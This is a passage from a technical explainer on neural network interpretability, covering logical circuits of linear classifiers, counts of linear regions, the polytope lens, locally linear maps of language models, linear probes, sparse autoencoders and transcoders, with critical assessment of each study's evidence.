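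The text exaggerates how much smaller the circuit is than the network. It gives the network's parameter count as about 700,000 in one place and about a million in another, but the appendix lists 1,743. The larger figures match an upper limit on the network's capacity, 709,558, which the appendix gives in the next column. Six linear classifiers with two inputs each have 18 weights and biases in total, so the circuit still has only about a hundredth as many numbers as the network.

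On the hardest data, the nine-layer network has 144 boundary patterns, while the six-layer network has only 19. For the larger network, the limit of B² is more than 20,000 atoms. There seems to have been only one network for each combination, so the jump may be an accident of training. Even so, a bigger network can end up with a much more complicated circuit for the same task.

The circuit has a second purpose, which is to explain why large networks often work well on new data even though they could have memorised their training data. A standard measure of a family of classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. A theorem from 1995 limits the VC dimension of a family of logical formulas to

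2k log₂(8eds)

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, s is the number of inequalities, d is their highest degree as polynomials, and e is about 2.718. A circuit with few boundary patterns has a small k and s. For the nine-layer network with the six-atom circuit, Snyder and Vishwanath get a limit of 335, compared with 709,558 from the network's size alone. They divide the limit by the number of training examples and take the square root to estimate how much accuracy may drop on new data.

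This isn't strictly a guarantee, because the theorem applies to a family chosen before training, and here the shape of the circuit comes from the trained network. Snyder and Vishwanath acknowledge this and call their use of the measure informal. It is safer to treat the figure as a description of how complicated the network's answer is. On the hardest data, the figure rises from 806 with six layers to 22,000 with nine, although they say it is relatively stable as networks grow.

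### Finding the boundary patterns

All these circuits depend on a list of boundary patterns, which Snyder and Vishwanath compiled by grid search. They ran the network on evenly spaced inputs, recorded the pattern and answer for each, and kept the patterns that appeared with both answers. If the grid is too coarse, a small region can fall between its points. The search then misses that region's pattern, and the circuit may lack an atom it needs to be exact.

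Grid search is practical with two inputs, since a grid with 100 points per side has only 10,000 points. But it is impossible for a small image with 784 pixels, where testing just two brightness levels per pixel would take 2^784 runs. Snyder and Vishwanath describe finding the boundary patterns efficiently from the weights as an important and particularly difficult open question.

Three papers make some progress on related problems. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) gives an algorithm for finding how a network's regions fit together, which determines the exact decision boundary. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* gives an explicit formula for the number of boundary pieces and tests it on artificial data. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) counts the pieces for maxout networks, whose neurons output the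 largest of several weighted sums, by checking every region in turn. This finds pieces that a grid of sample points could miss, but the computation grows with the total number of regions, many of which are nowhere near the boundary.

For their image experiments, Snyder and Vishwanath instead added a layer of four to six linear units, with no ReLUs, between the pixels and the first hidden layer, and trained it with the rest of the network. Every later neuron depends on the image only through these weighted sums of the pixels, so the grid search needs only four to six dimensions.

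Each atom is still a linear classifier of the pixels, but its weights, displayed as a picture, are always a blend of the same four to six pictures. Standard networks have no such bottleneck, so the experiments don't show that the method can explain them.

### Digits that name the parts of a circuit

The image experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks were trained to output no for the digits 0–4 and yes for 5–9, or the reverse. The training labels gave only the group each image belonged to, not the digit it showed.

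Snyder and Vishwanath interpreted a circuit by feeding it digits and recording which ones each component accepted. They report that components almost always separated individual digits, although the training labels did not. One circuit was orderly enough to describe in plain English. It came from a network with three hidden layers and six linear units, trained on 50,000 images. The network was 98% accurate in training and 94% accurate on other images.

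Another circuit, from a network with the same settings, was harder to make sense of. One component separated the two groups well except for many of the 7s. The circuit joined it by OR to a component that accepted both 7s and 0s. This let in the 0s by mistake, so the circuit removed them by an AND with a third component, which rejected the digits 0 to 3. Snyder and Vishwanath find this curious and can't say why accepting 0s should help.

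These descriptions come from the digits that each component accepts, not from reading any atom's weights. The published diagrams show components near the output, each of which combines many atoms. Someone could name any classifier in the same way, including a single neuron or a whole network, so the linear atoms make the circuit's logic exact but don't help to name its parts. Each atom also fails most of the conditions for reading a linear classifier directly, because it has a weight for each of 784 strongly correlated pixels.

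Snyder and Vishwanath had time for only 21 runs because their program was slow. They say that most of the runs were interesting and that they chose which circuits to publish mainly by whether the circuits would fit on a page. Earlier attempts with only a few digits had produced circuits too trivial to show. The published examples therefore establish that orderly circuits can occur, but not how often. Almost every run gave a slightly different circuit, so the description of one network may not hold for another trained in the same way.

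### Replacing a faulty component

The best evidence that the circuits are useful comes from repairing an overfit network. Snyder and Vishwanath trained a nine-layer network on 1,000 images, and it classified every training image correctly but only 78% of the test images.

Its circuit showed where much of the trouble was. One component handled most of the task but let through some 4s, which should have got a no. A second component appeared to catch them. The table shows the share of 4s that got a yes:

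| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| First component alone | 9% | 48% |
| Final answer | 0% | 45% |

The second component removed all the remaining 4s on the training images but almost none on the test images. It had memorised particular 4s rather than learning to recognise 4s in general.

Snyder and Vishwanath then replaced the faulty component with a new network, which they call a "prosthetic", trained to answer no to 4s and yes to the digits 5–9. They trained it with the same settings, using only 250 of the original training images. The share of test 4s that got a yes fell from 45% to 9%, and test accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. About a tenth of MNIST images are 4s, so better handling of 4s accounts for most of the gain.

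This is stronger evidence than a plausible commentary because the diagnosis led to a change that worked, but it is only one repair. Snyder and Vishwanath found the fault by comparing results on training and test images, then reported the improvement in test accuracy, so a fresh set of images would have been a fairer check. It is also unclear how much the repair depended on the circuit. A table of mistakes by digit would have revealed the problem with 4s, and someone could have joined the same prosthetic to the original network's output with an AND, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

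The repair also shows that naming components by what they accept is risky. "Excludes 4s" described the second component perfectly on the training images but was nearly useless as a description on new ones.

### A follow-up that gave up linear atoms

A few months later, *Interpretable Factorization for Neural Network ECG Models* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2020) applied the method to heartbeat recordings. The network was trained to distinguish normal rhythms from others using snippets of about one beat. It was 74% accurate, while other models of the time, which could use whole recordings, reached the low 80s.

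This time they stopped before the components became linear, arguing that there would be so many linear components that the circuit joining them would be too complicated to be useful. Their components are smaller neural networks, still black boxes, which they interpret by looking at the heartbeats whose classification each one determines. This gives up linearity, the feature that was supposed to make the atoms interpretable.

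The first step expressed the network's score as the smallest of three component scores, so a heartbeat counted as normal only if all three components agreed. Snyder and Vishwanath had by mistake left out a step that turns upside-down recordings the right way up, and one of the smaller components mostly handled the inverted heartbeats. A component like this could help someone discover a similar mistake in a hospital's data. But the researchers judged the components by eye, from thousands of overlaid curves, and didn't test whether cardiologists would read them the same way.

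The practical limits remained. Snyder and Vishwanath again used grid search, this time over the outputs of a layer they had narrowed to five neurons, and broke down only the part of the network after that layer. Some components did not determine the classification of any heartbeat, partly because the method is "only guaranteed to be correct, not minimal". They write that the method "works, but it's fragile", and they don't consider it ready for doctors to use. No independent group seems to have repeated either set of experiments.

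They say the hardest part is keeping the circuit small when layers have many neurons. Their example of a hard case is a boundary that closely approximates a circle with many flat pieces. If a network's boundary is a polygon with 1,000 sides, each on a different line, every exact circuit of linear classifiers needs at least 1,000 atoms, even though "inside the circle" would describe it almost perfectly.

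## Large networks have too many linear pieces to list

A boundary with 1,000 flat pieces is modest by the standards of large networks. For a network with one hidden layer, a formula gives the number of linear regions. Each of the n neurons switches on or off along its own hyperplane. If the hyperplanes are in general position, they cut the space of d inputs into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With two inputs, general position means that no two of the lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. Any other arrangement gives fewer regions.

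The example network N has three hidden neurons and two inputs, so the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. We can check this by drawing the lines one at a time. Two crossing lines make four regions. The third line crosses both, and the crossing points divide it into three pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, which adds three regions.

With 100 neurons and ten inputs, the sum is about 1.9 × 10^13. Reading all of these local classifiers at one per second would take about 600,000 years. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, every combination of on and off neurons occurs somewhere in the input space, and the sum is 2^n.

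### What depth adds

A deep network can have far more regions than a shallow one with the same number of neurons. Take one input and a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2R(x) − 4R(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in another back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding its output into a second copy of T gives a function that rises and falls twice, with four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number. Twenty layers of two neurons each produce over a million pieces, while a single layer of 40 neurons produces at most 41. Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the maximum number of linear regions also grows exponentially with depth in networks with more inputs.

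But this growth depends on carefully chosen weights. If we halve the weights 2 and −4 in every layer, the output never exceeds 0.5, so the second neuron in each later layer stays off. The network then has two pieces between 0 and 1, however deep it is.

Hanin and Rolnick studied typical networks instead of the worst case. They proved that with random weights, the average number of activation patterns is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of input dimensions. This limit does not depend on depth. In their experiments, the count stayed near that level during training, even when the task was to memorise the data.

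So the worst case is a poor guide to trained networks, because nothing suggests that training finds the weights that produce it. The typical count is a better guide, but it can still be very large because the number of inputs is still the exponent. With ten inputs, a network of 100 neurons can have trillions of regions, whether the neurons form one layer or several, and a photograph has thousands of inputs.

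Most of these regions contain no realistic input. Still, counting only the ones that data reaches doesn't help much if nearly every input has its own region, as in the credit-risk network.

### Reading regions in groups

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes reading linear regions in groups. It calls the regions polytopes and mostly studies regions of hidden activations, not of the original input. A polytope is the set of activations at a chosen layer that switch on the same neurons from that layer onwards. The experiments use InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model.

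Black and colleagues first argue that neurons and directions are inadequate units, though they accept that some directions have a clear meaning. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

They see problems with relying on directions alone. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so one feature partly activates the directions of others. ReLUs can suppress this interference if it stays below their thresholds. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars if its threshold is high enough that it fires only when both are active.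 An account that mentions only directions leaves out this threshold.

The second problem is that scaling a layer's activations can change which later neurons are on. Suppose a layer outputs a = 1 and b = 2, and the next two neurons compute R(a) and R(b − 3). Their outputs are 1 and 0. Doubling the activations to (2, 4) keeps their direction the same but changes the outputs to 2 and 1. The second neuron is now on, so later layers receive the two outputs in a different ratio.

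Black and colleagues tested this by multiplying a whole layer of InceptionV1's activations by a constant. The predicted class changed even though the direction of the activations in that layer did not. For example, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar made the network label it a cheetah. They argue that a fully linear network would have kept its prediction.

That is true only if the network has no biases. The apartment-price model is linear apart from a constant, yet doubling the inputs for the one-bathroom, 750-square-foot apartment raises its price from $840,000 to $1,940,000, which crosses a threshold of $1 million. A ReLU network without biases never changes its answer under scaling, because every sum is multiplied by the same positive factor and none changes sign. The experiment therefore shows that a direction's effect depends on its scale, but it doesn't show that the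 ReLUs are responsible.

Black and colleagues name each polytope by the activation pattern of the later neurons, which they call a spline code. This code also records the path that the activations take through the later layers. The codes of two polytopes that share a border normally differ in one digit. The number of digits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, therefore roughly indicates how differently the network treats the two polytopes.

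Black and colleagues therefore propose treating a group of nearby polytopes with similar linear maps as the unit of meaning. They compare single polytopes to atoms and these groups to molecules.

The comparison assumes that no single neuron has unusually large weights. In N, the patterns 100 and 101 differ by one digit, but their local formulas are x1 − 1 and 1 − x2, which use different inputs. One neuron among thousands would usually matter much less.

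### Three predictions

Black and colleagues made three predictions to find out whether polytopes have anything to do with meaning.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicts that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of polytopes, each with one meaning. To find such groups, the paper clusters nearby activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. Based on the images and words in the clusters, it judges that most have a single meaning. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and GPT-2 had clusters for DNA sequences and for particular emotional states.

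Clustering GPT-2's codes instead of its activations also worked. An early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. This is a little surprising, because a code records only which neurons are on. But the inequalities behind a code confine the activations to a small area, so much of the information about their size survives. (GPT-2's neurons switch on gradually, unlike ReLUs, so its codes don't mark out exact linear regions.)

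The comparison with directions was less favourable to polytopes. Black and colleagues approximated the activations in one GPT-2 layer as sums of 64 directions, then looked at which clusters lay closest to each direction. The directions also had largely single meanings, as did similar directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues count their first prediction as supported, but these results fit the rival view just as well. We would also expect clusters of similar activations in any network that treats similar inputs similarly. A sharper test would have started with a direction that has several meanings and checked whether each meaning belongs to a separate group of polytopes.

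The second prediction was that a trained network has more polytope borders between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes also tend to have activations that are further apart, so a fair test has to allow for distance. Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the ordinary distance between their activations. This gives a minimum density of borders between the two activations, because crossing the same bent border twice does not change the code.

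In trained InceptionV1, polytope borders were less dense between the activations of two images when the images belonged to the same class. The difference was small but statistically very clear (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output, where activations have more to do with class. An untrained network didn't show this difference. When the researchers measured the density along a path from one image's activations to another's, they found a similar but weak trend. Polytope borders therefore carry some information about classes, though probably not enough to find a class by looking for dense borders.

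The third prediction, again about scaling, was that if polytopes determine where a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where a scaled activation crosses many borders. Black and colleagues found that border density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. The peak appeared in every direction they tried, even for activations made of random noise, but not in an untrained network.

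But when they scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few borders. They concluded that the borders mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, and that the evidence only partly supports the third prediction.

An input's class can change while the input stays in the same linear region. In N, the input (0.5, −0.2) has the pattern 100 and a score of −0.5. Multiplying the input by three gives (1.5, −0.6), which has the same pattern and a score of 0.5. The answer changes from no to yes because the region contains part of the decision boundary.

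### Does the partition reveal meaning?

As a reader objected in an online discussion of the paper, every ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, even an untrained one with random weights. The partition's existence is therefore not evidence of what a network has learned. Advocates of polytopes as units have to show that polytopes correspond to meanings better than simpler units do.

The tests on untrained networks are the most relevant reply, since they suggest that training changes where the borders lie. But in the scaling tests, the untrained network's activations converged on the same output whatever the input was. Black and colleagues suspect a quirk of their version of InceptionV1 but did not investigate it. A comparison with an untrained network that responds normally to its input would have been more convincing.

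The same discussion covered a difficulty with language models, which repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Rescaling leaves a direction unchanged but may move the activations into another polytope, so it should push a model towards storing meaning in directions. The researchers found this reasonable, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes, and that polytopes matter for whatever a purely linear model can't explain. They added that polytopes would essentially be directions if every border passed through zero.

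But people who study directions don't assume the network is linear. They can interpret the directions before and after a nonlinear step, then try to explain how the step turns one set into the other. The disagreement is over whether polytopes make that explanation easier.

Clusters of polytopes, the network's linear pieces, don't yet seem to give readable units, mainly because clusters can't be combined. Suppose photographs differ in 20 independent yes-or-no properties, such as whether there is a duck and whether it is sunny. Twenty features can describe every photograph, but a method that puts each photograph in exactly one cluster needs over a million clusters, one for each combination. Black and colleagues acknowledge that polytopes do not yet let them break a network's representations into features that people can understand independently, and they are not sure that the benefits outweigh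 the drawbacks. They suggest looking for directions in the polytopes' codes instead of clusters, but they did not try it.

### A linear map for one text

Another option is to explain a single output instead of listing all the regions. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then computes another list of numbers, the output embedding, which determines the most likely next token.

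Golden uses the fact that each step of this computation multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. A ReLU already works this way, since it multiplies its sum by 1 or 0. Golden runs the model on a text and freezes the multipliers at the values they take for that text. There are three kinds:

- **Gates.** Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a smooth relative of the ReLU called Swish, which multiplies a sum z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. When z is 2, the multiplier is about 0.88 and the output about 1.76. Freezing the multiplier turns the step into 0.88z. Llama 3, from Meta, multiplies the Swish output by a second weighted sum, so Golden freezes the whole Swish output and leaves the second sum free.
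- **Attention weights.** An attention step mixes information from different tokens in proportions that the model works out from the text. Golden freezes the proportions, which leaves an ordinary weighted sum.
- **Normalisation.** This step divides a list of numbers by a measure of its spread. Golden freezes the divisor.

Because the linear layers in these models have no biases, everything left is multiplication and addition. The output embedding is therefore

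y = J0·x0 + J1·x1 + … + Jk·xk

where x0 to xk are the embeddings of the tokens and each J is a matrix. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is normally a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input, and that ordinary version would not reproduce the output. For Swish at z = 2, the slope is about 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, not 1.76.

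Golden applied the method to six families of models. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The error was about a millionth of the output's variation at 32-bit precision and about a thousandth at 16-bit precision. The revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses 64-bit precision on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

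Such small errors confirm that the program works, but they aren't evidence that the explanation is good. If we freeze every multiplier at its value for a text and apply the resulting map to the same text, the map must reproduce the network's output. Other ways of freezing would be just as exact. Suppose a step multiplies a by b, with a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing a leaves 2b, and freezing b leaves 3a. Both equal 6, but a reader would conclude from the first formula that the output depends on b and from the second that it depends on a.

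The choice matters most for attention, because some words may influence a prediction mainly by directing the model's attention to other words. When the attention weights are frozen, that influence is absorbed into the matrices, and the map doesn't show which words it came from.

### Why the map holds for only one text

A ReLU's multiplier stays the same throughout a linear region, but a Swish multiplier changes whenever z does. If the multiplier is fixed at its value for z = 2, the formula gives 2.64 at z = 3, where the true output is 2.86, and −1.76 at z = −2, where the true output is −0.24. Attention weights and normalisation divisors also vary continuously. The revised paper therefore calls the models "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear, and says the map can be extremely different even a short distance away.

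Golden replies that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are whole tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between one token's embedding and another's. But people do want to know what happens when one word replaces another, and the map doesn't reliably predict that. It therefore fails the test of readability even for a slightly different sentence.

The matrices are also very large. An embedding in the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 3,072 numbers, so each input token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries, and a text of eight tokens needs about 75 million. Computing them took about ten seconds on one graphics processor, and each token the model writes requires a new set. At that speed, computing the matrices for a 600-token answer would take 100 minutes, even if longer texts didn't slow the computation down. Golden used a faster method on texts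 of over 400 tokens. It computes only the strongest parts of each matrix, so the reconstruction is no longer exact.

### What the matrices contain

Golden interprets the matrices using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength called its singular value. Golden then looks for the tokens whose embeddings are closest to each direction.

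For one test text, "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 predicted "most" as the next word (Marin is the county across the Golden Gate Bridge from San Francisco). The strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to words from the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to it.

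Golden also made a map for each layer's output. In early layers the directions were unreadable. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, words about bridges, highways and exits were clear by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", became prominent later.

A few parts dominated each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 102/100 = 1.02, and a result this close to 1 means that one part is far stronger than the rest. Across 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in a Llama model and 1.01 in a Qwen model. Golden concludes that a few directions are enough to approximate the whole computation. That may be right for the output embedding as a whole, but a matrix can have a low stable rank and still have many weak parts. For example, one singular value of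 10 and a hundred values of 1 give a stable rank of 2. The weak parts could still determine which of two almost equally likely words the model ranks higher.

The words attached to these directions are suggestive, but the errors of 10⁻¹³ can make them look like stronger evidence than they are. The revised paper proposes that the strongest direction usually sets up a grammatical framework of common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see", but only 21 of the 100 phrases fit that pattern in both models.

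Golden's steering test goes further because it changes what a model writes. Golden computed a map from the input to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate". When a model processed an unrelated text, he applied this map to the new text's embeddings and blended the result into the same layer. Qwen 3 normally continued "Here is a painting of the" with a confusing description of two people beside a building. With steering, it described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 normally continued "I'm going to arizona to see the" by writing about the Grand Canyon. With steering, it added a hike on a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge".

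The revised paper takes this as confirmation that the map captures real meanings. The evidence is one example for each of three models, which Golden calls pilot results. These examples also apply the map to texts where it is not exact. If one part dominates each matrix, the map probably produces much the same direction for any text, so adding a fixed list of numbers to the layer might have worked as well. Golden doesn't report that comparison.

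### Averaging the maps

A map that works for only one text is hard to learn from, so one option is to average over many texts. The "Jacobian lens", which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, averages ordinary Jacobians, without Golden's frozen multipliers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes the method as measuring how a small change in an intermediate layer affects the final layer, then averaging the result over prompts and token positions. Combining this average with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activations along that direction should make the model more likely to output that token.

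The persona paper uses these directions as a dictionary. It describes a new direction by approximating it as a sum of a few token directions and by listing the tokens whose directions match it most and least. A person can then read a short list of words instead of millions of numbers, and the same dictionary works for every text.

But the average may not describe any particular text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". This is true even in N. If each of its seven regions is counted once, the average weights are 1/7 on x1 and 1/7 on x2. No region has those weights, and at (5, −1) the average has the wrong sign for x2, since a small increase in x2 lowers the score there.

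## Threshold units that read a network's hidden activations

A linear classifier can also take a network's hidden activations as its inputs. One such classifier can often replace several that use the original inputs. The example network N(x) = R(x1) + R(x2) − R(x1 + x2 − 2) − 1 outputs yes whenever the total positive input, R(x1) + R(x2), is at least 1. Stating that condition in terms of x1 and x2 takes three linear classifiers joined by OR. Stating it in terms of the first two hidden activations takes only one, with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.

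But hidden activations, like the hidden neurons in extracted rules, usually have no names, and a language model has thousands of them for each token at each layer.

### Linear probes

The simplest classifier of this kind is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio described in 2016. To train one, researchers pick a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They run the network on labelled examples and record the activations at one layer. Then they train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and test it on new examples. Repeating this at every layer shows where the property becomes easy to read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many kinds of information present in activations.

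A probe's result depends on exactly what it is built to detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes that classified them as the current player's or the opponent's were 99% accurate in a middle layer. So when a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the researchers didn't think of.

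A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A probe on the third hidden neuron of N can detect perfectly whether x1 + x2 exceeds 2, yet that neuron never affects the answer. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A probe's weights can also mislead, as any linear classifier's can, because a large weight may only cancel noise.

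### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only properties that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, learns its own set of properties. It processes the activations for one token as follows:

1. It takes the list of activations, a, from one layer.
2. Each of its units computes a weighted sum, w·a + b, with its own weights and bias.
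3. An activation function sets most of these sums to zero. The JumpReLU function gives each unit a learned threshold, keeps the sum if it exceeds the threshold, and otherwise outputs zero.
4. Each unit has an output direction, which is a list of numbers as long as a. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's output and adds up the results to reconstruct a.

Training adjusts the weights, biases, thresholds and output directions together. It rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises activity, so that only a few units are on at once. There are usually far more units than activations.

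A JumpReLU unit is on when w·a + b exceeds its threshold, so its detector is a linear threshold unit. The unit's output direction, which can differ from the detector's weights w, determines what the unit adds to the reconstruction.

The threshold matters because directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three units, with output directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Each detector uses its unit's output direction as its weights and has no bias. If the activations are (5, 0), five times the first direction, the three sums are 5, 3 and 0. A ReLU keeps both the 5 and the 3, so the reconstruction is (6.8, 2.4). With a threshold of 4.5, JumpReLU keeps only the 5 and reconstructs (5, 0). A ReLU with a bias of −4.5 also turns on only the first unit, but reduces that unit's output to 0.5.

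This threshold works only for a narrow range of strengths. If the activations are four times the first direction, no unit turns on. If they are six times the second direction, the third unit's sum is 4.8, so it turns on incorrectly.

### Units named from examples

Although a detector is a linear classifier, reading its weights is rarely useful, because there are thousands of them and they multiply activations that have no names. Researchers instead usually look at the texts that activate the detector most strongly and name it after what those texts have in common. For detectors in later layers, they also look at which tokens the detector makes more likely.

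The inputs that activate a unit most strongly can be a poor guide to everything it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's performance changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of 0.258% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for about 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. The problem may be less severe for autoencoder units, which are active on far fewer inputs than ordinary neurons like these.

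But naming autoencoder-like units from examples can also go wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how language models add two-digit numbers. One unit responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but they initially thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. No such test exists for units that seem to represent, say, different reasons to refuse a request.

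### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a mathematical definition of a basic unit. They call their units atoms, but these atoms are directions in the hidden activations that combine by addition, unlike the classifiers in a logical circuit. A set of directions counts as a set of atoms if it meets three conditions:

- Every list of activations is a weighted sum of the directions.
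- Each sum uses at most K directions.
- Any two directions are nearly at right angles.

A network could store its activations in stretched coordinates and still produce the same output, but the stretching would change the angles between directions. Hu and colleagues therefore measure angles in a way that depends on the set of directions itself.

Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means that the directions coincide. Hu and colleagues use a result from signal processing: if

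μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no list of activations can be written as two different sums of at most K atoms. There is only one answer to the question of which atoms are present.

The three-unit example shows why both μ and K matter. The second and third directions have an ordinary overlap of 0.8. If only one direction can be active at a time, the limit is 1, so the condition holds. If two can be active, the limit falls to 1/3 and the condition fails. The activations (3, 4) are then ambiguous because they equal five times the second direction and also three times the first plus four times the third.

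Hu and colleagues measure how close real units come to this ideal in two ways. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the units reproduce. Stability is the highest percentage q for which the condition holds without the most extreme cases, which are the pairs of directions with the largest overlaps and the inputs with the most active units. A stability of 98% means that the condition holds once the top 2% of each are excluded.

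Neurons have high fidelity, because using them as units loses nothing, but low stability. Hu and colleagues then compared Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders, with several types that they trained themselves. These are the results for Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, on text from Wikipedia, averaged over six layers:

| Autoencoder | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
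| Gemma Scope, larger version | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

TopK keeps the 50 largest sums and sets the rest to zero. BiJumpReLU, which Hu and colleagues introduced, has two thresholds per unit and turns the unit on if its sum is above the positive threshold or below the negative one. It had the highest average fidelity and stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The models included two image generators.

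A BiJumpReLU unit is equivalent to two linear classifiers with opposite weights, joined by OR. A reader may therefore have to learn two meanings for each unit, one for positive sums and one for negative sums.

The stability scores depend heavily on how many units are active. With 50 active units, the limit on overlap is 1/99. Gemma2-2B has 2,304 activations at each of these layers, so about 37% of random pairs of directions would overlap by less than that. TopK's 39% is therefore close to what random directions would score. With 20 active units, random directions would score about 78%, and with ten, nearly 99%. A high stability score thus mostly shows that few units are active. High fidelity with so few units is harder to achieve, and random directions would not achieve it.

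A stability of 99.8% still falls well short of the strict condition. The autoencoders for Gemma2-2B had about 221,000 units, which form over 24 billion pairs of directions. Ignoring the worst 0.2% means ignoring around 50 million pairs, any of which could make some combination of units ambiguous.

Hu and colleagues also give a theorem that suitable thresholds turn on exactly the right units if the overlaps are small enough and every active atom is strong enough. The theorem shows that such thresholds exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The reconstruction can still be wrong, although Hu and colleagues claim it is exact under these conditions. For example, if two active atoms overlap by 0.2 and each has a strength of 5, each detector's sum is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. The right units are on, but the reconstruction is 20% too large.

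Fidelity and stability don't measure meaning. Hu and colleagues say that being distinguishable is necessary but not sufficient for a unit to have one clear meaning. They tested meaning separately by sampling ten units per setting and up to ten inputs that activated each unit. They used a language model, with manual checks, to look for the largest group of inputs that fitted a single description, except for the image generators, where people judged the inputs. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder type, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.71 with stability.

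The test is fairly lenient, because a unit gets a perfect score if one description fits all ten inputs, even if that description also fits thousands of inputs that leave the unit off. A person who knew only the description might therefore predict the unit's behaviour badly.

A comparison with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings down into small components, gave less support to the idea that each atom is a human concept. Only about 1% of the components matched a single atom almost perfectly. Combinations of atoms matched much better, but most components needed more than six atoms. The search kept adding atoms as long as the match improved, so some of the improvement was guaranteed by the method.

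The measures also don't account for whether hidden activations affect the network's output. An autoencoder trained on the hidden activations of N would need to represent even the irrelevant third neuron to get high fidelity. Conversely, the few per cent of variation that an autoencoder misses may affect the output.

### Tracing a computation through threshold units

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to connect units like these to explain how a language model produces particular outputs. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time.

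Each layer of a language model typically has an attention step and an MLP, which is an ordinary block of neurons. Both read from a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs and kept the attention steps.

The replacement is a kind of transcoder. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored replacing MLPs with transcoders that have more units but few active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, whose units they call features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Features use JumpReLU, so they too are threshold units.

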